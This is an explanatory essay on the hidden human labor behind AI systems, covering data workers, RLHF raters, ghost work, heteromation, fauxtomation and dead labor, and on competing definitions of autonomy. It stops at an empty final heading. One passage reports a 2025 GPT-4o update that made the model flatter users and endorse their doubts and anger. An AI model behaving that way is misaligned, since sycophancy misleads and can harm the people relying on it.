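# Hidden Human Labor Behind AI and What It Shows About AI Autonomy

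## How AI systems are built, and where people come in

Hidden human labor in artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do, unseen by users, to make, check and run AI systems. Some are paid to label images, write sample answers or screen violent material. Others are unpaid and may not know they contributed. Companies sell many of the resulting systems as autonomous, which raises the question of whether a system acts on its own if people made it able to act or still help it act.

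Some researchers who study digital labor think AI is not autonomous. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, a 2026 essay, calls autonomous intelligence a "convenient fiction" and points to human work at every stage, from cleaning training data to giving driverless vehicles live remote help. Much of this is what Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri named ghost work, the unseen on-demand labor that keeps websites and apps running. Whether this work shows that AI is not autonomous depends largely on when people do it and what they contribute, so it helps to follow one system from development to use.

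An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Asked to prepare slides for a talk, an agent can search the web, read a few pages, draft the slides and save a file without anyone touching the keyboard. The agent is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next.

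### Text and pretraining

The model starts from text that people wrote for other readers. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the training text for the company's flagship model at more than 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, conversations with users of its products, and synthetic text from other models. The crawled material goes back to about March 2013. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists printed texts that the company acquired.

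The largest group of contributors never took a job in AI. They are reference writers, programmers and people arguing on forums, and they supply sentences, code and explanations. Most of them never agreed to this in any ordinary sense. Both companies say their crawlers obey robots.txt, a file that lets a website's owner tell crawlers to keep out, but people who comment on the site don't get that choice. Some authors have sued, alleging that AI companies trained on their books without permission or payment.

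Engineers and data workers then make this mass of data usable by removing duplicates, filtering out harmful pages and deciding what stays. Automated filters miss nuance, as *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy* points out, so content moderators review the doubtful material themselves. Where the web lacks the right data, workers may have to produce it. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) describe tasks in which workers record themselves reading aloud, or upload selfies and photographs of rooms in their homes. Williams and Miceli also include unpaid website visitors who help train AI when they solve a reCAPTCHA puzzle to prove they are human.

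The next stage is pretraining. The model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out useless. A program shows the model a stretch of text, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights very slightly to make that token more probable. This repeats across the whole collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

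Annotators don't have to mark the answers during pretraining, because the text already contains them. Most of the people working at this stage are engineers, who design the network, start the run and deal with whatever breaks.

The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but is poor at answering questions. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a large base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments that look like leftover web page text. A model with further training gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

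### Example answers

That further training is called post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as highly labor-intensive. It usually begins with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples paired with the right answers. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) explains the idea with pictures of animals. People tag each picture "dog" or "other", and an algorithm learns from these examples how to sort untagged pictures. For a language model, each example pairs a request with a good reply.

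The best-documented case is InstructGPT, an older model that preceded ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe using a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote the kind of replies they wanted from the model. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts (a prompt is the text a user gives the model). Developers now also pay for expertise. OpenAI worked with "experienced professionals" to create data for GPT-6 Astra that represents real office and knowledge work, which may well include making slides. Some example answers also come from other models.

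It is hard to say how many people do such work for a current model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models. The figure of 40 contractors from 2022 is not a reliable basis for estimating the size of today's workforce.

### What a rater's choice changes

A good example shows a model one acceptable reply but not which of two acceptable replies is better, so developers also use human raters and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model trained to predict what human raters prefer.

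One of Lambert's examples suits the slide-making agent. A user writes that they are panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One candidate answer briskly tells them that they'll be fine and should practice a few times, sleep, and stop overthinking it. The other says the worry is normal and suggests practicing once, picking one or two points for the audience to remember, and then getting some rest. Suppose a rater reads both and picks the second.

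The rater's click is added to a collection of comparisons and does not yet change the language model. InstructGPT's collection covered 33,000 prompts. Engineers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, until it tends to score the answers raters picked above the ones they passed over. The language model then writes answers to new prompts, with no rater present. The reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring word choices more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

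The model might have opened with the brisk reply in 60 of 100 attempts before this training and in 20 of 100 after it (these numbers are invented). The rater's preference is now part of many tiny adjustments to the weights, rather than a written rule like "be kind to nervous speakers". These adjustments also affect replies to prompts that no rater saw, such as one from someone dreading a job interview. Ouyang and colleagues found this kind of spillover in InstructGPT, which sometimes followed instructions in languages that hardly appeared in its post-training data.

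A relatively small amount of labor had a large effect on InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights) to the original with 175 billion. The contractors who supplied the training data belonged to the same small team that did most of the judging, which could have biased the result, but raters who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general.

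The practice continues. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is a developer's report on a new model) that it engages workers through data work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety, and do adversarial testing, which means trying to provoke bad behavior.

### Rewards from a program

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that comparisons are slow and expensive to collect at scale. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring, and its score is called a verifiable reward. For example, the program can test code the model writes or compare the model's solution to an equation with the known answer. A program could check that the agent's slides open properly and that the figures in a chart add up, but not whether the talk will hold an audience's attention.

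These scores still depend on people to choose the problems, write the tests and supply the reference answers. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) lists reliance on human annotation as a limitation of both this method and RLHF. The division of labor is changing, though. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Axios (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra is its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training.

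### Testing, release and use

Before release, developers save copies of the model at various points and test them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the people involved: staff with long experience of the models, who spend hours talking to the new one; red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior; and a small number of users, who try it in a side-by-side trial. They contribute scores, complaints and hunches, and the company then decides whether to launch.

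Engineers also have to turn the model into an agent. A language model alone only produces text, so engineers surround it with software, often called scaffolding, that acts on that text. When the model writes a request for a web search, the scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The model can open files or save notes in the same way. Engineers may also add filters that block dangerous requests and outputs.

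Deployment makes the finished system available for use. The weights set during training normally stay fixed while people use it. If a user tells the agent to stop using bullet points, it can comply for the rest of the session because the instruction is now part of its input, and a saved note can carry the instruction into later sessions. Neither changes the weights, which are the same for every user. Users provide the goal, and sometimes corrections or an approval along the way.

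Users also play a part in later retraining, which can change a model's weights. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. OpenAI concluded that this reward probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. A few expert testers had sensed before the launch that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its numbers looked good.

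The repair shows two ways to change a deployed system. On Sunday night, staff rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This changed the model's behavior but not its weights. On Monday, they began restoring the previous version of the model. By then, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training.

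### Three kinds of dependence

The agent depends on people for all of this work, though at different times. **Training-time dependence** means that the system needed people's work to gain its abilities. A swimmer who learned from a childhood instructor can still cross a lake alone. The slide-making agent depends in this way on the writers, annotators, raters and engineers of the earlier stages, and its weights would stay the same if they all quit.

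A system has **run-time dependence** if it fails at its task unless people work while it runs. An old elevator that needs an attendant at the lever is an example. The agent would have this dependence if a hidden worker read the charts that it could not read, or if it reliably got stuck until the user stepped in. It is not dependent just because a user watches and could step in, or because a user makes the opening request, which sets the task without doing any of it.

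A system has **upkeep dependence** if its performance decays unless people keep repairing, correcting or retraining it. A piano stays in tune through a concert without a tuner present, but goes out of tune over the following months if nobody tunes it. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so an agent built on it must look up later events or go without them until someone retrains or replaces the model. Tools that read websites break when the layouts change, and chips in data centers fail. These problems need not stop an agent from finishing tonight's slides.

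One person can be involved in more than one way. A user who fixes a muddled slide halfway through an agent's task gives run-time help if the agent would otherwise have failed. If the user then clicks thumbs-down and the developer trains on that click, the user has also done a little unpaid work on the next model's abilities.

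## Ghost work, heteromation and the claim that autonomy is staged

Scholars of digital labor have coined several terms for the human work around AI, which overlap but refer to different things. A user who clicks thumbs-down, and so helps train the next model, does what Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi call heteromated labor. This probably isn't what Gray and Suri call ghost work, because the user wasn't hired and nobody pretends that users don't exist. Writers often cite the terms together as evidence that machines don't really act on their own, though some of the scholars behind them were more interested in wages than in machines.

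### Ghost work and the last mile

In *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) explain that this work usually reaches people through an application programming interface (API), a set of instructions that one program accepts from another. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks, a programmer can write code that sends a task to a person, collects the answer and pays for it, much as the code would call other software.

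Gray and Suri give an example from Uber, with imagined characters based on workers they had met. A driver shaves off his beard, and Uber's software flags his account because his morning selfie no longer matches the photo on file. A woman in Hyderabad, India, compares the two photos while a timer runs down on her screen. She decides that they show the same man and approves him, and he picks up a passenger who knows nothing about the check. Gray and Suri put the rate of such checks at one in every 100 US pickups, or roughly 13,000 a day.

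Another worker, Justin, labels pictures of couches so that a search engine can learn to recognize a camelback couch. Justin and the woman in Hyderabad both do ghost work, but the systems depend on them differently. If all the photo checkers quit, drivers who had just shaved couldn't get their photos approved, whereas the search engine would still find camelback couches if Justin quit. So knowing that a product has ghost workers behind it doesn't settle whether it depends on them at run time.

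In MIT Technology Review's *The AI gig economy is coming for you*, an interview about the book, Gray said that on-demand work "arguably becomes ghost work when the proposition is that there are no humans involved". This definition depends on how a company presents its product as well as how it organizes the labor. A firm that sells captions typed by on-demand workers creates ghost work if it presents them as the output of software, but not if it is open about the people typing them. Gray also said that the conditions, not the task itself, make such work good or bad.

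The boundaries of the term "ghost work" are unclear. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noted that Gray and Suri sometimes include platform workers of all sorts, although the core idea is unseen support for AI. Their figure of about 20 million ghost workers seems to be an example. It comes from a Pew Research Center estimate of how many US adults earned money from on-demand tasks in a year, a much wider group than the people who help AI systems.

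Gray and Suri use a separate idea, the "paradox of automation's last mile", to explain why the work keeps coming. They define the last mile as the gap between what a person can do and what a computer can do. After developers automate a task, people step in to handle cases that nobody foresaw. Their answers help train the software until it can handle those cases, and then the workers move on to whatever engineers want to automate next. The need for workers also grows as technology creates new tasks. For example, companies had little reason to screen social media posts before the web became mainstream.

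This paradox concerns the total supply of tasks. A machine could still do any given task alone, and the paradox assumes that this keeps happening, since otherwise workers would never move on to new tasks. Gray and Suri write that the desire to eliminate human labor "always generates new tasks for humans", but also that nobody can be sure whether the last mile will ever end. The second statement is safer, because a five-year study can't establish an "always". Their most direct claim about machines is that, except for some basic decisions, "today's artificial intelligence can't function without humans in the loop", which refers to AI as of 2019.

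### Heteromation

The word "heteromation" replaces the "auto" (self) in "automation" with "hetero" (other). Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* (2014) describes a historical shift from automation, whose designers tried to keep people out of nearly every part of a system, to heteromation, which pushes critical tasks onto end users, who become "indispensable mediators".

The 2014 definition of heteromation requires a system that can't do without its users. Ekbia and Nardi's *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism* (2017) defines it instead as the extraction of economic value from free or low-cost labor in computer networks, which mainly requires that someone profit from cheap work. *Automation and Heteromation*, a blog post by Nardi and Ekbia from the same year, lists self-checkout, citizen science, computer gaming, online reviews and Mechanical Turk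 among the examples. Many of these have little to do with a machine falling short. Someone who reviews a restaurant for free adds to the value of the review site, but the review isn't passed off as the work of software.

A case from Brazil helps separate heteromation from ghost work. Irani (2021) recounts it in *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, her review of the 2017 book. Brazilian banks placed "self-service" kiosks in shops and offices far from the cities. Shop owners and internet café workers repair the kiosks and help customers by turning what they want into the right series of operations, but they receive no share of what the bank earns from this. The kiosks are heteromated because the banks profit from unpaid help. But the helpers work in plain sight of the customer, so they fit Gray's definition of ghost work poorly. Irani also faults the book for neglecting feminist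 and race scholarship on whose work people dismiss as menial or machine-like. On her account, Mechanical Turk continues a division from early computing, when scientists got the credit while human "computers" did the calculations.

In the robotics paper *On the Margins of the Machine*, Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović (2015) make the boldest claim about machines in this line of work, that a heteromated system "is not ever actually autonomous". They contrast heteromation with "mixed autonomy", in which a robot does some tasks alone and asks people for help with others. One of their cases is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owners have to clear the floor, block off places where it gets stuck and sometimes rescue it. Another is PARO, a furry robot seal for people with dementia. Researchers who watched PARO in a US nursing home found that residents often ignored it until staff or other residents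 drew them in.

People contribute a lot in both cases, but the cases don't quite support "not ever". An owner who moves the chairs and leaves for work has helped the Roomba, but the Roomba still does the vacuuming. It depends on people at run time only to the extent that it would get stuck without a rescue. PARO responds to touch and sound with no caregiver steering it, and Ekbia and colleagues themselves call it "technically autonomous" in passing. The caregivers are necessary for the benefit, a calmer and more sociable patient. That makes PARO non-autonomous only if autonomy means producing the whole benefit without anyone's help.

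Nemer and Sobral (2025) extend the idea to AI in general. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, they argue that platforms such as Mechanical Turk hide the people who annotate data, moderate content and check facts, and so create an "illusion of machinic intelligence". Ekbia and Nardi were mainly concerned with the terms on which people work. In their 2017 post, they call the debate over AI replacing people "a false battle", because people are still working and the real change is in those terms.

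### Digital labor and fauxtomation

Digital labor is the broadest of the terms. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) applies it to any activity, paid or unpaid, that platforms break into tasks and turn into data. Uber drivers, Facebook moderators and people who post videos for free all do digital labor in this sense.

Casilli adds the idea of "inconspicuous production", which he takes from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, to describe the part of a job that people don't notice. People notice a lawyer arguing in court but not putting evidence in files, and a food courier delivering meals but not maintaining a bike. Mechanical Turk counts the tasks workers complete but not the time they spend on research and payment problems. Casilli takes "ghost work" to mean the work of uncredited data trainers, whereas inconspicuous production occurs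 in every occupation.

Casilli therefore argues that engineers can automate the noticeable parts of a job because they can describe them precisely, but that the unnoticed parts often depend on context and common sense. His example is a language model that can more easily give the natural logarithm of pi than work out how many feet fit in a shoe. The example comes from a 2020 paper about GPT-3, so it's weak evidence about current models. Casilli also thinks full automation may be impossible, since models need fresh human data to keep up with a changing world.

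Fauxtomation is Astra Taylor's word for automation that is partly a pretense. In *The Automation Charade* (2018), Taylor argues that people rarely wonder how everyday services work and so give automation too much credit, "reinforcing the illusion that machines are smarter than they really are". Her claim compares what machines seem to do with what they actually do, so it can hold even when software does most of a job. For example, it would be fauxtomation if customers believed that software handled all of a company's emails when it handled 80% and hidden staff wrote the rest.

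Some writers have stretched the word "fauxtomation" to cover training. Working Library's *Fauxtomation*, a reading note on Taylor, mentions tools that automatically identify dogs and cars in photos, and the thousands of badly paid people whose tedious work made those tools possible. Their labor explains how the tools learned to identify dogs, but it doesn't make the identification fake, because nobody is secretly looking at the user's photo.

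### Dead labor and fetishism

The oldest ideas in this debate come from Karl Marx, who used "dead labor" for past work stored in things such as machines, and "living labor" for the work people are doing now. *The Fetish of Autonomy*, Kirk's essay in the geography journal *Antipode*, applies the distinction to AI. Servers, datasets, model designs and the writing that models learn from all result from past work.

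Fetishism, in Marx's sense, means treating something that comes from relations between people as if it belonged to the product itself. A shopper may think of a coat's value as something in the cloth and forget about the people who sewed it. Kirk thinks people make the same mistake with AI, which "appears to possess independent intelligence, despite being wholly dependent on labor". He says technology executives, startup founders and government contractors have a material interest in perpetuating this mistake.

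Kirk has a good case about credit and money. People who admire a chatbot's fluency but forget the writers it learned from leave out a large part of the explanation. But a dishwasher is dead labor too, and it washes plates without its designers present. We can't tell from the dead labor in a machine how much the machine does without help.

Kirk also makes the stronger claim that AI systems are lifeless mechanisms that only living labor can animate. Much of his evidence concerns past work. He cites workers in Kenya, some earning as little as $1.32 an hour, who filtered violent and sexual content out of training data for ChatGPT. He writes that a model appears intelligent only because thousands of people "have already evaluated and shaped its outputs". Past work is dead labor in Marx's sense, so showing that the finished model also needs living labor would require evidence of ongoing work.

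Kirk imagines a future AI that can do even the hidden labor on its own. Ghost work would then be obsolete, and he expects either extreme inequality or a socialist restructuring to follow. Such a system would still contain an enormous amount of dead labor, so on Kirk's account an AI could exist only because of past workers' labor and still run without any current workers.

These accounts differ in how much they claim about workers, pay, public belief and machines:

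| Concept | Who works | Who gets paid | What the public believes | What the machine can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost work | People whom companies hire on demand through software | Workers, by the task, with few protections | That no people are involved | Nothing in the definition; the last-mile idea adds that AI still needs help at its limits |
| Heteromation | Users, volunteers and low-paid workers | Mostly the owners; workers get little or nothing | Often, that the activity is play or self-service | It can't do without people (2014 and 2015); not essential to the 2017 definition |
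| Digital labor | Platform workers and ordinary users | Some workers, and many users not at all | That much of the activity isn't work | Tasks that rest on common sense resist automation |
| Fauxtomation | People behind a supposedly automatic service | Not the main point, though their labor loses value | That the service is more automatic than it is | Less than people think |
| Dead labor and fetishism | Past and present workers along the whole supply chain | Owners keep much of the value | That intelligence belongs to the machine alone | No direct claim about what it can do unattended |

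### If the workers stopped today

None of these terms sorts the work by what it does for a running system. Tubaro and colleagues come closest, placing micro-work on a continuum between preparation, verification and impersonation. Micro-work consists of small tasks, such as tagging a photo or transcribing a sentence, that workers pick up on online platforms for small payments. One way to connect this scheme with the three kinds of dependence is to ask what a system already in use would lose if all the workers in one category stopped today.

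Preparation means making or labeling training data. Some workers recorded several ways of asking a virtual assistant about the weather. Others circled tomatoes in pictures of salads. One of them gathered that the pictures were for a nutrition app, while another could only suppose that the work was useful to someone. If these workers stop, an app that has learned to recognize tomatoes will still recognize them, but its developer may struggle to teach it to recognize radishes. This training-time dependence becomes upkeep dependence when the developer needs fresh data because the world has changed.

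In verification, people check a system's output. One woman, J., spent six months working on the French version of a virtual assistant. She listened to recordings of users, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, compared them with the assistant's transcriptions and corrected its mistakes. She also tagged background sounds that might explain the errors. The assistant has upkeep dependence on this work. If J. and her colleagues stop, it will at first recognize speech as well as before, but it will keep making the same mistakes, and new names and slang will probably add to them.

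People can also check the software's work before the user sees it. Julie Desk, a French start-up, sold an assistant that scheduled meetings by email. The company said in 2016 that its software did 80% of the work correctly and people corrected the other 20%, but a human operator had to approve every reply before it went out. Because the company chose to require this approval, no replies could go out without the operators, which makes the software look less capable than it was. By the company's own figures, most of the work would still have been right if the replies had gone out unchecked. The operators were strictly necessary only for the mistakes, although the company couldn't know in advance which replies contained them.

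Impersonation happens when people do the task in the machine's place. Google Duplex phoned restaurants to book tables, and as of May 2019 people placed up to 25% of the calls. Duplex depended on people at run time for that share. If they had stopped, up to a quarter of the bookings would have been at risk, but the software would have carried on with the rest. Before Julie Desk had any software, the assistant depended entirely on its founders, who spent eight months answering every request by hand to find patterns they could code.

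Real cases often fall between these categories, as Tubaro and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who corrects an answer in real time is checking the system and also doing part of its job, and the correction may go into the next training set. Some micro-work fits none of the categories, such as "click farms", where clients pay workers to like or share pages, which distorts the popularity measures that search engines use. Tubaro and colleagues say their prediction that AI will always need micro-work holds only as long as developers rely on statistical learning and investors stay enthusiastic.

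### Four versions of the thesis

*Behind the Curtain*, a 2026 Just Tech essay by a researcher who spent a year inside a robotics lab, argues that the machine autonomy in headlines "is not a real feature. It is a performance". It also argues that the workers who support this autonomy have to stay out of sight.

The essay opens with a humanoid robot that had failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. One night it succeeded, with jittery movements, and the engineers cheered. The success became one second of a demo video, which left out the failed attempts and the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the space around its limits or done the work for it. Repairs on the lab's humanoid could take two weeks. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system, two engineers laughed and said there were "thirty possibilities". The essay also describes public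 demonstrations in which hidden operators steered the robots, and it concludes that the people behind the robots did what the robots appeared to do.

Together with Kirk's essay, this makes an argument that doesn't depend on proving that any one company lied. To call a machine autonomous, people have to leave its workers out of the description. Researchers find workers wherever they look, whether in training, during the task or in repair. So the ability belongs to the people and equipment together, and companies credit it to the machine because that attracts money and makes labor look dispensable.

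The argument combines four claims that can be true or false separately:

- The fakery claim: some companies sell a service as automatic when people secretly perform it.
- The continuing-work claim: AI systems need people to keep working, either during the task or on upkeep.
- The stored-work claim: AI's abilities are past human work, held in data, designs and weights.
- The interest claim: talk of machine autonomy serves the people who own the machines.

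The essay's evidence is spread across all four claims. Hidden operators at a demonstration support the fakery claim, long repairs support the continuing-work claim, and conference talks that present robots as the answer to labor shortages support the interest claim. The bottle example is harder to classify because the essay doesn't make clear whether anyone was guiding the arm on the night it worked. If nobody was, the robot opened the bottle itself, and the months of effort are stored work.

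Of the four, fakery is the easiest to prove in a single case but the hardest to generalize from. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a start-up that sold personalized luxury travel recommendations, supposedly from an automated system. The company sent all the work to people in Madagascar. In 2019, the investment firm MMC Ventures reviewed over 2,800 supposed AI start-ups in Europe and found evidence of AI that matched what they were offering in about 60% of them. Newspapers stressed the other 40%, but a lack of evidence for AI doesn't prove that those companies used hidden workers. Some may just have been running ordinary software.

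A fake is also weak evidence of what AI needs. Tubaro and colleagues think that start-ups cheat largely because machine learning is expensive. Labeling every pixel of an image costs a few dollars, compared with a cent or two for assigning it a simple category, and the company also needs engineers and powerful hardware. It may hire people because they're cheaper, even though an AI system would have worked. A fake isn't an example of stored work either, since the travel company had no trained model to store it in.

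A machine can also rely on stored work without relying on continuing work, or the reverse. A player piano can play a pianist's performance from a paper roll when the pianist is absent, though the pianist may deserve most of the credit for the music. A robot that had somehow taught itself every movement would still break down and need engineers to repair it, but that need wouldn't show where its abilities had come from.

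Evidence about motives needs the most care, because a statement can be both profitable and true. According to *The Rise of the Robots Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, e-flux's summary of Taylor's essay, she argues that capitalists and technologists have tried hard to make people expect mass automation. That is a good reason to check their claims, but doing so still requires examining the machines. Other companies have an incentive to emphasize human labor instead. Lionbridge, which sells data work to AI developers, advertised "Machine intelligence, powered by humans".

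The interest claim could be true even if machines were highly autonomous. Kirk objects that companies use AI to justify layoffs and cuts to public services. His objection would arguably be more urgent if AI could do the jobs being cut, because companies could then more easily make the layoffs permanent.

Some evidence supports two of the claims together. If a system depends on people at run time and the company hides their work, the product is also partly a fake. This combination counts most directly against a claim that the machine did the task alone. To establish it, a researcher has to find out who was working at the time and what would have happened without them. Evidence about annotators' wages or the origins of training data can't show this.

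Just Tech's essay argues that asking whether machines are really autonomous "misses a more important question", namely whose work makes them seem so and how it burdens those people. In the lab, a junior researcher felt he had no control over whether his efforts would ever produce results, and veteran engineers told the author much the same. The essay argues that junior and insecure staff carry most of the burden while institutions collect the credit. That complaint doesn't depend on the claim that autonomy isn't real, because the engineers would deserve recognition for those months of failed attempts even if the robot went on to open every later bottle without human help.

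## What autonomy means to labor scholars, engineers and philosophers

Autonomy means self-government, and people once used the word mainly of Greek city-states. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, notes that it now usually refers to making informed, uncoerced decisions, whereas engineers adopted it for machines more flexible than a conveyor belt. Labor scholars often use it to mean doing without human work. A single paper can mix these senses. Ekbia and colleagues, for example, call PARO, the robot seal, "technically autonomous" but deny that heteromated systems are ever autonomous.

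### Working without a person

Engineers usually call a system autonomous if it works without someone running it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". The European Union's AI Act similarly describes AI systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, which a recital explains as some independence from human involvement.

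Feng and colleagues rank agents by what is left for the user to do. In their example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy, and the user's role changes while the agent's model and tools stay the same. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on request. A collaborator splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent does the planning and most of the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off switch.

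These roles describe the user, whoever made the request, so they can miss a hidden worker. Suppose the agent can't read a chart and a worker in another country quietly reads it. The user is still only an observer, so the agent seems to belong at the top level, even though it would have failed alone. The user can also be another AI system. An agent that keeps asking such a user for approval ranks low even if no person is involved. For questions about hidden labor, it is better to count everyone who works during the task. Operational autonomy is therefore the degree to which a system in use carries out a task without human involvement, whether by users or by anyone else.

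Running without people isn't quite enough to make a program autonomous, though. A program that prints the first hundred prime numbers needs nobody once it has started, but Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, point out that its programmer settled every step in advance. They compare it with a program that buys shares in whichever company scores best on certain criteria. When two companies tie, one version asks its owner to choose, and another picks one itself, perhaps alphabetically or at random. Both versions respond to data that arrives while they run, but the second is more autonomous because it needs no human decision.

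For Johnson and Verdicchio, autonomy also depends on the range of things a machine can do. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor is more autonomous than one on a timer, and a robot that waters every garden in the area is more autonomous still. But a wide range and little need for help don't always go together. A thermostat runs unattended for months but only switches the heating on and off, while a coding agent may ask its user a question every ten minutes as it rewrites half a program. Which is more autonomous depends on how much weight we give to range and to working without help.

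### Ability and permission

An agent may also ask for help it doesn't need. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, because developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action or let a limited one run alone. Their example of a limited agent has only a calculator but runs many calculations in the background, unsupervised.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil use one scale for what an agent is technically able to do and another for how much it may do in a particular deployment. They compare the agent to an employee who can do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. The permission scale runs from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for one small task at a time, to "mind off", where people set policies in advance and the agent makes decisions within them. An agent's ability sets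 the upper limit on its permission, which also depends partly on whether people can undo a mistake. Programmers can reverse a coding agent's changes to a code repository, but nobody can take back a command that an agent has sent to a chemical plant. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay on the lower three of five levels, whatever the agents could do. Julie Desk set a similar limit when it required an operator to approve every email, although by its own figures most of the emails were already right.

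Tests of autonomy can measure an agent's ability as well as what it is permitted to do. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on some tasks with no help, then gradually adding help until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that reaches that rate with no help gets the top level of autonomy. This procedure finds the least help an agent needs, which is closer to ability than to the design decision in their definition. That minimum may be more useful for the labor debate, because finding it directly tests run-time dependence.

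### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

A US Defense Science Board report on autonomy prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). One common misconception the paper describes is that autonomy is a single property. Bradshaw and colleagues divide it into self-sufficiency, which is how well an agent can look after itself, and self-directedness, which is how far it is free of control by others.

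A person can have a lot of self-direction and little self-sufficiency, or the reverse. A woman who is paralyzed may need a carer to dress her and drive her to work and still decide for herself where she works. A soldier on a long patrol may carry all the food and equipment he needs while following someone else's orders at every step.

For a machine, self-sufficiency means meeting its own needs for resources, repair and help. A robot vacuum that returns to its charger has a little of it, and would have more if it could unclog its own brushes. Today's AI systems generally have very little. Even an agent that works all night without asking a question runs on servers that technicians maintain. The agent depends on them for upkeep, but that doesn't put them in charge of what it writes.

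Some engineers openly acknowledge this need for people. Bradshaw and colleagues' seven myths, as listed on a University of Colorado page, include the idea that full autonomy, once achieved, removes the need for human collaboration. They agree with the labor scholars on this point.

### Choosing one's own ends

Philosophers often require more of an autonomous agent than engineers do. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' sense "oddly weak" because it assumes that an agent has a fixed goal and requires only that the agent can pursue it unguided. In philosophy, autonomy is the capacity to "give oneself the law", or to decide for oneself one's goal or principle of action. Totschnig calls this full autonomy, and it is also known as self-legislation. The idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who defines autonomy as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself" (quoted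 in Pianca and Santucci, 2022, *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*).

Many writers on the future of AI doubt that a machine could rationally change its own goal. They reason that an agent judges every option by its present goal. An agent whose only goal is to win at Go would therefore refuse to switch to chess, because switching would lead to fewer wins at Go.

Pianca and Santucci report three replies from Totschnig: people sometimes change their ultimate aims, so a rational machine might too; the ability to review one's aims is a sign of intelligence; and an agent's understanding of its own goal may change as it learns more about the world. The third seems the strongest, at least for a vague goal. An agent that aims to keep people healthy can't simply protect that goal from change while it is still working out what health is. The reply is less convincing for Go,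 where the rules define exactly what counts as a win. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, reads Totschnig as saying that an agent's values would control any change of goal, which leaves open where the values come from.

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook on the ethics of AI, sets a similarly high standard. A fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own plan for its life and adapt the plan in light of experience. Wheeler thinks machines could approach this by degrees, and he borrows three measures from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. They are how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behavior, how far those mechanisms arise within the agent and not from an outside design, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. A Go program that learned by playing against itself does well on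 experience but has no way to wonder whether Go is worth playing. (Whether a goal that someone else implanted can ever become an agent's own is a further dispute, about history.)

Rehak has a related reason for denying that today's AI systems are autonomous. People set the goals and rules these systems follow, so he prefers the term "automated driving" to "autonomous driving." His objection does not depend on hidden workers and would apply equally to a car that never received remote help.

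### Answering to no one

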